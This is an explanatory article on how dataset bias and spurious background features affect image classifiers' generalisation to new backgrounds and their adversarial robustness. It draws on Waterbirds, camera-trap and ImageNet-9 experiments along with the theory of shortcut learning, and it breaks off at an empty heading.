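# How training-data diversity and dataset bias affect adversarial robustness and generalisation to unseen backgrounds

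## What dataset bias, spurious features and adversarial robustness mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels such as "cow" to pictures, after training on a large collection of pictures labelled by people. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial classifier from Clarifai on three photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. For another seaside photograph, they included "mammal" but not "cow".

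Three pictures are weak evidence, but "Recognition in Terra Incognita" also reports a controlled test with camera traps, which are cameras fixed in the wild that fire when an animal passes. Each camera photographs almost the same background every time. A network trained on photographs from ten sites in the American Southwest mislabelled 19.06% of photographs taken at those sites on other days, excluding empty frames. It mislabelled 41.04% at nine other sites in the same region with the same species. The mix of species was similar at the old and new sites, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. But lighting and camera type also vary between sites, so the background may not explain all of it.

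In a picture of a cow, the animal's shape is a core feature, a part of the input that determines the correct label. Grass is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label "cow" in the training data but does not determine it. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the training distribution by using spurious features. Most shortcuts arise from dataset bias, a systematic difference between the training data and the situations in which people use the model. This bias usually comes from how someone collected the data. The camera-trap experiment also shows that a dataset's size and diversity are separate quantities, since its 13,553 training photographs came from only ten sites.

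The usual way to fit a classifier is standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as the model's answer gets worse, standard training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

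Training favours any feature that lowers the average training loss, whether core or spurious. The shortcut is often also the simpler rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the correct rule on every training input but has a shorter description. Shortcuts become a problem under distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model meets in use. An unseen background, whether a new scene or a familiar scene with an unfamiliar animal in it, is one such shift.

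### Why a good held-out score does not carry over

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which are examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. Because the split is random, both sets have the same distribution (they are "i.i.d.", or independent and identically distributed), so a good score is evidence that the model will do well on more data from that source. But the test set also shares the source's biases. If nine in ten cows in the training images stand on grass, about nine in ten in the test images will too, and a model that detects grass instead of cows can still score well.

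In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. All three rules give the right answers on held-out images with the same layout, so testing on those images cannot show which one the network learned. When the experimenters broke the link between position and label, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position. The review also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from its training hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance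 from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a model can come to rely on a spurious feature. Sometimes the spurious feature carries information that the core feature lacks. For example, doctors had drawn ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous, partly on evidence outside the photograph, so the best-scoring model on that data had to use the ink. In other cases, which the paper calls underspecification, the core feature would suffice, but many different models score equally well on the held-out test and the training procedure returns an arbitrary one of them. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that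 fixes a network's starting weights. The networks scored equally well on held-out data but differently on tests designed to probe their behaviour in other conditions. They found this pattern in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records.

Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that accuracy on the training distribution correlated strongly with accuracy on new distributions across the models they studied. However, they found this correlation in particular models and datasets, and no held-out test can establish that it applies to another model or dataset. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained sets of models with similar held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere, and concluded that held-out validation is not a reliable way to choose a model for new conditions without further assumptions.

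### Three tests that people run together

"Robust" can refer to any of three measurements. In the formulas below, $f$ is the classifier, $P$ is the training distribution, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Average accuracy on a new distribution $Q$ is the share of correct answers on data from somewhere else, such as the nine new camera sites:

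$$\mathrm{Acc}_{Q}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Worst-group accuracy requires someone to divide the data into groups $g$ beforehand, usually one for each pairing of label and background. The score is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{worst}}(f) = \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way classified the training images of every group correctly, but in testing it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average can easily hide such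 a failure because a group of 56 images makes up only about 1.2% of the training set. At that share, a model could get every image in the group wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. However, the test covers only groups defined in advance. Waterbirds has four, which pair each type of bird with land or water, so a bird against open sky belongs to none of them.

Robust accuracy keeps the original data and lets an attacker alter each input, within a set $S$ of permitted changes $\delta$, after seeing what the input is:

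$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\min_{\delta\in S}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)=y]$$

An input counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted change. Researchers can't test every change, so they run the strongest attack they have and report the classifier's accuracy under it. A better attack may later lower that figure. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify.

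A high score on one of these tests does not imply a high score on another. For example, a classifier could label a picture "cow" whenever the picture's average greenness exceeds some threshold. Tiny changes to the pixels barely change the average, so the classifier's robust accuracy would stay close to its ordinary accuracy, but it would miss nearly every cow on a beach.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

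Robust accuracy means nothing until someone specifies $S$. Most research bounds the size of the change with a norm, a measure of length, and calls the bound the perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$). Two norms dominate:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, while the l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which an 8-bit file records in steps of 1/255. With an l-infinity budget of 1/255, the attacker can change every pixel by up to one step. With an l2 budget of 1, the attacker can turn a single black pixel white and leave the rest unchanged, or change all 50,176 pixels by 1/224 each, which is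 slightly more than one step.

Changes this small can matter because they add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a model that multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For the grey picture and a one-step budget, the increase is about $197m$. In the same paper, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, gave to a photograph. For that network, 0.007 equalled the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

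Other changes are easy to see but do not change the correct label, such as moving the cow from a pasture to a beach or, in text, replacing a word with a synonym. Changing the background alters a large part of the picture by a large amount, so it falls far outside any budget of the kind described above, and robustness within the budget does not guarantee robustness to it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used l-infinity budgets and left fuller notions of similarity between images to future research.

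Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can compute how the loss responds to each pixel. Black-box attackers lack that access. Some can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Others know roughly what kind of network the target is and what data it was trained on, so they train a substitute and try inputs that fool it on the target. This is called a transfer attack. A threat model specifies what changes an attacker can make and what the attacker knows, and a robustness figure is hard to interpret without one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

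That network was a product of adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues stated as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each training example, adversarial training finds the permitted change that raises the loss $L$ the most, and it chooses parameters that keep the loss low under that change. Sagawa and colleagues also replace the average with a worst case, but they take the maximum over groups of examples, whereas adversarial training takes it over changes to a single example. Neither maximum includes the other unless $S$, the set of permitted changes, includes background changes.

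### Where the two lines of research began

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) is the best-known early demonstration of dataset bias in object recognition. Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added images, even though many of the collections were meant to sample the visual world as widely as possible. When they cropped the images to show only cars, the classifier could still identify the source among five collections 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet included many racing cars.

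They then trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. Average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking pictures with cars above pictures without, was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they did not. The comparison is rough because some collections are easier than others; a classifier trained on ImageNet to recognise "person" scored higher on other collections than on ImageNet. Torralba and Efros suggested four causes: collectors choose certain kinds of scene, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, labellers disagree about what a category covers, and the pictures without the object may not be varied enough. A boat classifier, for example, may learn to detect water unless its training images include plenty of rivers, lakes and sea with no boat. Deep networks did not immediately solve the problem. *A Deeper Look at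 Dataset Bias* (2015) still described generalisation across collections as an open problem that needed new research directions.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest l2 change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They found one for every image they tried, usually too faint to notice. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% accuracy, while tailored changes less than a tenth as large reduced it to zero. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of adversarial examples in deep networks.

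In one experiment, they split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and tested the second network on digits altered to fool the first. The smallest alterations that fooled the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. Enlarging the alterations by about 40% on average raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The weakness therefore could not be a quirk of one sample of images, although both halves came from the same source.

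Research on generalisation to new distributions and research on adversarial attacks have been more separate than their subject matter would suggest. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, observed that work on new distributions largely reported accuracy on the training distribution and the new ones, while work on attacks reported accuracy on the training distribution and under attack. Readers therefore could not tell how a method designed for new distributions affected accuracy under attack, or how a defence against attacks affected accuracy on new distributions. Some researchers have tried to connect the two areas. Geirhos and colleagues treat failures under invisible changes and failures on new backgrounds as symptoms of shortcut learning, and *Predicting is not Understanding* proposes that the concept of underspecification might cover both.

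## How a skewed training set teaches a model to use the background

A dataset usually picks up links between objects and backgrounds from the sources of its images. YFCC100M, one of the largest public image collections, holds about 99.2 million photographs that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, according to *YFCC100M* (2015). Nobody chose these photographs to represent the visual world. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) notes that the collection leans towards the United States and that some users contributed far more than others. A classifier tagged around 44 million items as "Outdoor", the most common concept, and around 11 million as "People", according to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025). *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) attributes the outdoor skew to Flickr itself,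 where people tend to post personal photographs, landscapes and social occasions. Collections scraped from ordinary web pages lean towards advertisements, infographics and other professionally made graphics.

The background becomes a spurious feature when it varies with the label, so an excess of landscapes does not create a shortcut by itself. Photographers' habits often link backgrounds to labels. In ImageNet, most pictures labelled "tench", a freshwater fish, show an angler holding the fish, and most "butterfly" pictures also show flowers, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Medical data has the same problem when one hospital supplies most of the sick patients and another most of the healthy ones. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional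 Robustness*, cite COVID-19 models that relied on hospital-specific markers, much like the pneumonia classifier. Similarly, if a camera trap photographed mostly coyotes, the background at that location would become linked to the label "coyote".

### The arithmetic of Waterbirds

In natural photographs it is hard to say how strongly background and label go together. Waterbirds makes the link countable, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the scene behind each bird. They used an ocean or lake for water and a bamboo or broadleaf forest for land, and put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting training groups:

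| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that labels every image with a water background "waterbird" and every image with a land background "landbird" is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) and wrong on all 240 images in the two minority groups. Always answering "landbird" would score 76.8%, so the background reveals a lot about the label. Land backgrounds predict the label more reliably than water backgrounds. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) calculates that 98.4% of the training images with a land background show landbirds, but only 85.2% of those with a water background show waterbirds. This is because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so the 5% of landbirds that appear on water make up 14.8% of the images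 with a water background.

The test set splits each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each, so classifying by background alone would get exactly half of the images right. However, Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each of the four groups' accuracies by that group's share of the training set, and many later papers do the same. Classifying by background alone would then average 95.0%, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

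In principle, the bird's shape is enough to label every image correctly, so a model could fit the training data without using the background. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models learn to use it anyway.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces its decision boundary needs. One cut is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero on some scale and all negative ones to the left, but a classifier needs four cuts if the two classes alternate in five bands along the scale. They trained networks on data in which one simple feature and several more complicated ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature, even when there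 were 249 complicated ones. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complicated ones and reached 100% accuracy.

They repeated the test with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. To find out which half a trained network used, they replaced one half at a time with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen picture. Replacing the digit reduced performance to chance, while replacing the photograph had no effect on the network's answers and almost none on its confidence. Four architectures behaved this way. The photographs were learnable too, since one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on them alone.

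The bias can reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift. In another experiment, the simple feature could give the right answer at most 95% of the time, while each complicated feature could give it every time. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on held-out data. The bias also makes networks easier to attack, because an attacker can fool a network by altering the one feature it uses. When Shah and colleagues computed a single small pattern to add to every stacked picture, 99.3% of the pattern's l2 budget went to the digit. Neither adversarial training nor averaging several networks got the networks to use the complicated features.

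The data in these experiments were designed to make some features simpler than others. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that a similar difference explains failures on real photographs, with a forest being simpler than a bird in the sense of needing fewer cuts, but they did not measure this in photographs.

### Geometric and statistical skew

A model can learn to rely on the background even when the background is no simpler than the core feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks in which a straight boundary on the core feature always gives the correct label, while the background agrees with the label only part of the time. Linear classifiers still relied on the background. The paper traces this to two properties of the training data, which it calls geometric skew and statistical skew.

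Geometric skew concerns the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Under common loss functions, a linear classifier that can separate its training data approaches the boundary with the largest margin if training continues for long enough. That boundary also has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, let $x_c$ measure how much the bird looks like a waterbird, and let $x_s$ be $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. Training then approaches the solution of

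$$\min_{w_c,\,w_s}\; w_c^2 + w_s^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y\,(w_c x_c + w_s x_s) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example.}$$

Suppose first that every bird is equally easy to recognise, so that $x_c = y$. The majority examples require $w_c + w_s \ge 1$ and the minority examples require $w_c - w_s \ge 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. The classifier therefore gives the background no weight, however rare the minority examples are, provided each class has at least one.

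Real birds vary, and a group of thousands will usually contain harder cases than a group of fifty. Suppose the hardest majority birds have $y x_c = 1$ and the hardest minority birds have $y x_c = 3$. The constraints become $w_c + w_s \ge 1$ and $3w_c - w_s \ge 1$. Using the bird alone still requires $w_c = 1$, which gives a squared length of 1. Setting $w_c = w_s = \tfrac{1}{2}$ also satisfies both constraints and has a squared length of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the largest-margin classifier gives the background as much weight as the bird. A new waterbird on land that is slightly harder than any in training, with $x_c = 0.8$, then scores $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$ and is misclassified as a landbird, whereas a classifier that used the bird alone would get it right.

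Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version for their class of tasks. Let $r$ be the length of the weights needed to separate the minority examples by core features alone, divided by the length needed for the whole training set. With background values of $\pm 1$, the weight on the background satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

At $r = 0.01$ the background weight is at least 0.8, and at $r = 1$ it cannot be positive. The argument depends on larger groups needing larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not prove it. They suspect it happens because larger samples include more rare and difficult examples.

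Statistical skew arises from the proportions of the groups and because training stops after a finite number of steps. In the earlier case, every bird is equally easy and the largest-margin classifier gives the background no weight. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, typically starts near zero, where all examples have about the same loss. The first step therefore moves each weight in proportion to the average of label times feature. That average is 1 for the bird and $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ for the background, where $p$ is the share of examples whose background agrees with the label. In Waterbirds, $p$ is 95%, so after the first step the background has nine-tenths of the weight of the bird.

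Later steps correct this very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Under an exponential loss, the background weight in this example levels off at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1.5 for $p = 0.95$ and larger when the correlation is stronger. The bird's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time. Halving the background's weight relative to the bird's therefore requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

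The two skews occur together in ordinary data, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment that contained only one of them. They made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change which examples lie nearest the boundary, so the geometry stayed the same. Yet on both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained on the duplicated set lost more accuracy when the spurious feature changed than networks trained without the duplicates. Repeating typical pictures can therefore strengthen a shortcut without adding new information.

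### Why a larger model can do worse on small groups

One correction is to multiply the loss on each example by the inverse of its group's share, so that 56 waterbirds on land count for as much as 3,498 landbirds on land. This removes the bias in the first gradient step, but it does not change the largest-margin solution, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

Large networks run into this limit because they can fit every training example. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes with the reweighted loss. Overparameterisation means making a model much larger than it needs to be to fit the training set without error. One test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387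 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Worst-group error rose above 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data, even though average error fell. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the lowest for models that fitted all the training data was 42.4%.

Larger models had higher worst-group error only under the reweighted loss. With standard training, worst-group error was high at every size. Earlier experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest why. When they applied a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every image, standard training reached only 35.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group in training and 21.3% in testing. Minority groups contain so few images that errors on them barely raise the average loss, so a constrained model misclassifies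 them during training. An unconstrained model fits those images but often fails on new ones of the same kind.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the effect of model size through memorisation, which means fitting an example using incidental details that don't help with any other image. They argue that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. On Waterbirds, a rule based on the background leaves 240 images to memorise, about 5% of the training set. A rule based on the bird leaves every image in which the bird is too small, blurred or unusual for the model to recognise. If there are more than 240 such images, the background rule needs less memorisation. They also proved that, in a linear model, the squared length of the weights needed to rely on the spurious feature (like the background) grows with the size of the minority, while that needed to rely on the core feature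 (like the bird) grows with the size of the whole dataset, provided the core feature is noisy enough.

Their simulations support the explanation. When 90% of the 3,000 examples were in the majority groups and the core feature was much noisier than the spurious one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the largest models had about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better on the worst group than every small model. Larger models therefore do harm when the groups are imbalanced, and discarding data to balance them can help. Cutting every Waterbirds group down to 56 images leaves 224, less than 5% of the training set. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset of this kind had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. The large network's average error was also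 slightly lower.

### Core features that the model learns but hardly uses

A model whose answers follow the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. The layers of an image network convert a picture into a list of numbers, its learned features, and the last layer multiplies these by weights to produce an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether the fault lay in the features or in those final weights. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, and tested each network twice, with the backgrounds in place and with plain grey instead. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

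| Training images whose background matches the bird | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When the misleading background was removed, all three networks recognised birds about equally well, including the one trained without any images of waterbirds on land. Information about the bird had been present, but the background had more influence on the predictions.

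This suggested a repair that takes little compute, called deep feature reweighting. After training a network in the standard way, they replaced its last layer with a new one fitted on a small set with equal numbers from each group. For Waterbirds, they drew that set from the validation images, using all 133 waterbirds on land and 133 images from each of the other groups. They repeated this with ten random subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as one would expect when the model stops using a feature that helps on the majority.

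The result was slightly better than the 91.4% of group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which trains the whole network to reduce its loss on the worst-performing group and needs a group label for every training image. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) applied the same last-layer retraining to networks from standard training and from group DRO and found similar accuracy, so group DRO's advantage came mostly from better last-layer weights. The same paper found that how a network is pretrained strongly affects the quality of its features. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned many of their bird features there. Pretraining is not always necessary, though, as Kirichenko and colleagues also recovered core features from networks trained from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues.

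### When retraining the last layer fails

In those stacked pictures, when the top digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new last layer could recover the core feature from the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. At 100% agreement, the original networks scored zero on their worst group. A new last layer still recovered the core feature if the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Shah and colleagues had tested only the 100% case and had measured what the network used rather than what it had stored, so the two sets of results are compatible.

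*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) measured the loss on digits paired with perfectly correlated CIFAR-10 photographs. Retraining raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, well short of a baseline network's 87.75%. The network with the shortcut had lost some fine distinctions, but it could still tell broad categories such as vehicles and animals apart 96.83% of the time, nearly as often as the baseline. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) offers an explanation: once simple features classify the training set perfectly, training can erase other features present in the network's random starting weights.

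Sometimes the information survives in earlier layers but not in the last. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted the new classifier on features selected from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. *Freeze then Train* (2022) concludes from a theoretical analysis that standard training learns core features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that core and spurious features may not occupy separate parts of a network when data is scarce or when both are about equally complex, which would make it harder for a new last layer to use one without the other.

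The method also needs a balanced set to retrain on. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports that, without any minority images, the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.7% to 15.1%.

### Very large web datasets are still biased

Waterbirds is small and artificial, but collections of many millions of images also have detectable biases. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated Torralba and Efros's dataset-identification experiment with modern networks. It used three collections that should be hard to tell apart because they are large and varied: YFCC, with 100 million Flickr images; CC, with 12 million image-caption pairs from the web; and DataComp, with a billion such pairs. The networks usually identified which dataset a held-out image came from, even though they classified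 each image separately and so could not use statistics that emerge only across many images.

A recognisable source becomes a shortcut only when someone combines sources that supply different labels, as with the hospitals, or uses the model on pictures from elsewhere. The result still shows that large, apparently varied datasets carry traces of how they were collected, and cleaning the data can add new ones. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* found that DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image of the three datasets, probably because its makers kept web images that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to centre on a single object.

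*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that bias in encoders that match pictures with text is linked to their training data. It also warns that figures for a whole collection may not describe the part a model used. For example, the 15 million pairs commonly taken from YFCC100M were selected for their English text, and nobody knows how closely their photographs reflect the rest. In 2026, Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a general-purpose vision-language model, on Waterbirds without training it on the task. They instructed it to ignore the background, and it scored 86.5% overall but 70.6% on its worst group.

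## How much image models depend on backgrounds

The direct way to measure background reliance is to change the background, keep the object the same and count the extra mistakes, but other things tend to change too. A new location brings different lighting, an object pasted onto a new scene has visible edges, and a polar bear on grass may be further from the camera than one on snow. Much of the disagreement about how far models rely on backgrounds stems from these side effects.

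### Camera traps at new locations

In an early controlled experiment with camera-trap photographs, published in 2018, Beery and colleagues found that a network's error rose from 19% at familiar sites to 41% at new ones. To reduce the influence of the scenery, they trained another classifier on photographs cropped to a box around the animal. Its error was 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping roughly halved the gap, from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, but the relative increase in error was larger for crops (140%) than for whole photographs (115%). The crops still contained some scenery, and cropping does not remove differences in lighting or camera type.

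Finding the animal was easier than identifying it. A detector, which draws a box around the animal, had an average precision of 77.1 at familiar sites and 70.2 at new ones. The cameras take bursts of up to five frames, and when the detector could rely on its most confident frame in each burst, the scores were almost equal (84.8 and 84.1). A classifier that saw the whole photograph, also relying on its most confident frame in each burst, still had an error of 34.5% at new sites, against 17.7% at familiar ones. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed a workaround in which a general detector finds the animals and a second model identifies them, after training on a small set of labelled photographs that includes the new region.

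Training on more photographs from the same sites helped little. In a supplementary test on cropped images, training on a quarter, half and all of the photographs gave accuracies of 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% at new sites. Going from two training sites to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected that far more than ten would narrow the gap. They estimated from loosely fitted trend lines that a model needed 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the same error rate at new sites as it reached with 500 at familiar ones. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these photographs, along with pictures from the Serengeti, to test how well models carry over between regions.

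### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Editing photographs avoids the differences in lighting and camera type. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test images each. They called the result ImageNet-9. They located each object with the boxes that ImageNet's annotators had drawn, or traced its outline with a program called GrabCut, and then made seven edited versions of the dataset:

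| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with a repeated strip of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Blacked out along its outline | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
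| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |

Backgrounds alone carry a lot of information about the label. Models trained on any of the three versions without objects reached about 40–50% accuracy, both on test images edited in the same way and on the original images, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy may come from the hole where the object used to be, since its size hints at the class. A model trained only on objects against black had no scenery to learn from, but it still scored about 23% on images without objects.

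Backgrounds can be informative without a model using them when the object is visible. To measure that use, Xiao and colleagues calculated the background gap, which is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions contain pasted objects, so visible edges and other editing flaws affect both scores. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the whole of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Of the roughly 20 points lost between the original images and Mixed-Rand, about 14 are lost even when the new background comes from the right class, so the background gap is 6 points.

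The background gap was 6–14 points for models trained on ImageNet and 13–22 points for models trained on IN-9L, a larger version of ImageNet-9 that also includes images without annotated boxes. ResNet-50's gap was 6.0 points after training on ImageNet and 14.3 after training on IN-9L. The ImageNet models were also much less accurate when shown only backgrounds, scoring 12–21% on Only-BG-T, compared with 42–46% for the IN-9L models.

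Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for this difference. ImageNet has finer classes, and telling 116 breeds of dog apart may force a model to look at the dog. But when they trained models on the same images with 144 fine labels instead of nine broad ones, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. ImageNet is also larger, but varying the size of the training set sixteenfold barely changed the gap, although larger sets raised accuracy on every version. They did not explain the difference but suggested that images from other classes might be responsible.

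Across ImageNet models, higher accuracy on the ordinary test went with higher accuracy on every edited version. More accurate models therefore got more information from backgrounds, but they improved faster on objects with misleading backgrounds, so the background gap tended to narrow. Among the models trained on IN-9L, the least accurate on the original images (86.7%) had a gap of 22.0 points, and the most accurate (97.6%) had a gap of 13.0 points.

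A model trained on the original photographs classified about 35% of the test images correctly when given the whole picture but incorrectly when the object appeared on a random background. Xiao and colleagues described these images as requiring the background. The figure is probably too high, because only the random-background versions were edited, so it includes mistakes caused by the editing.

### Searching for the worst background

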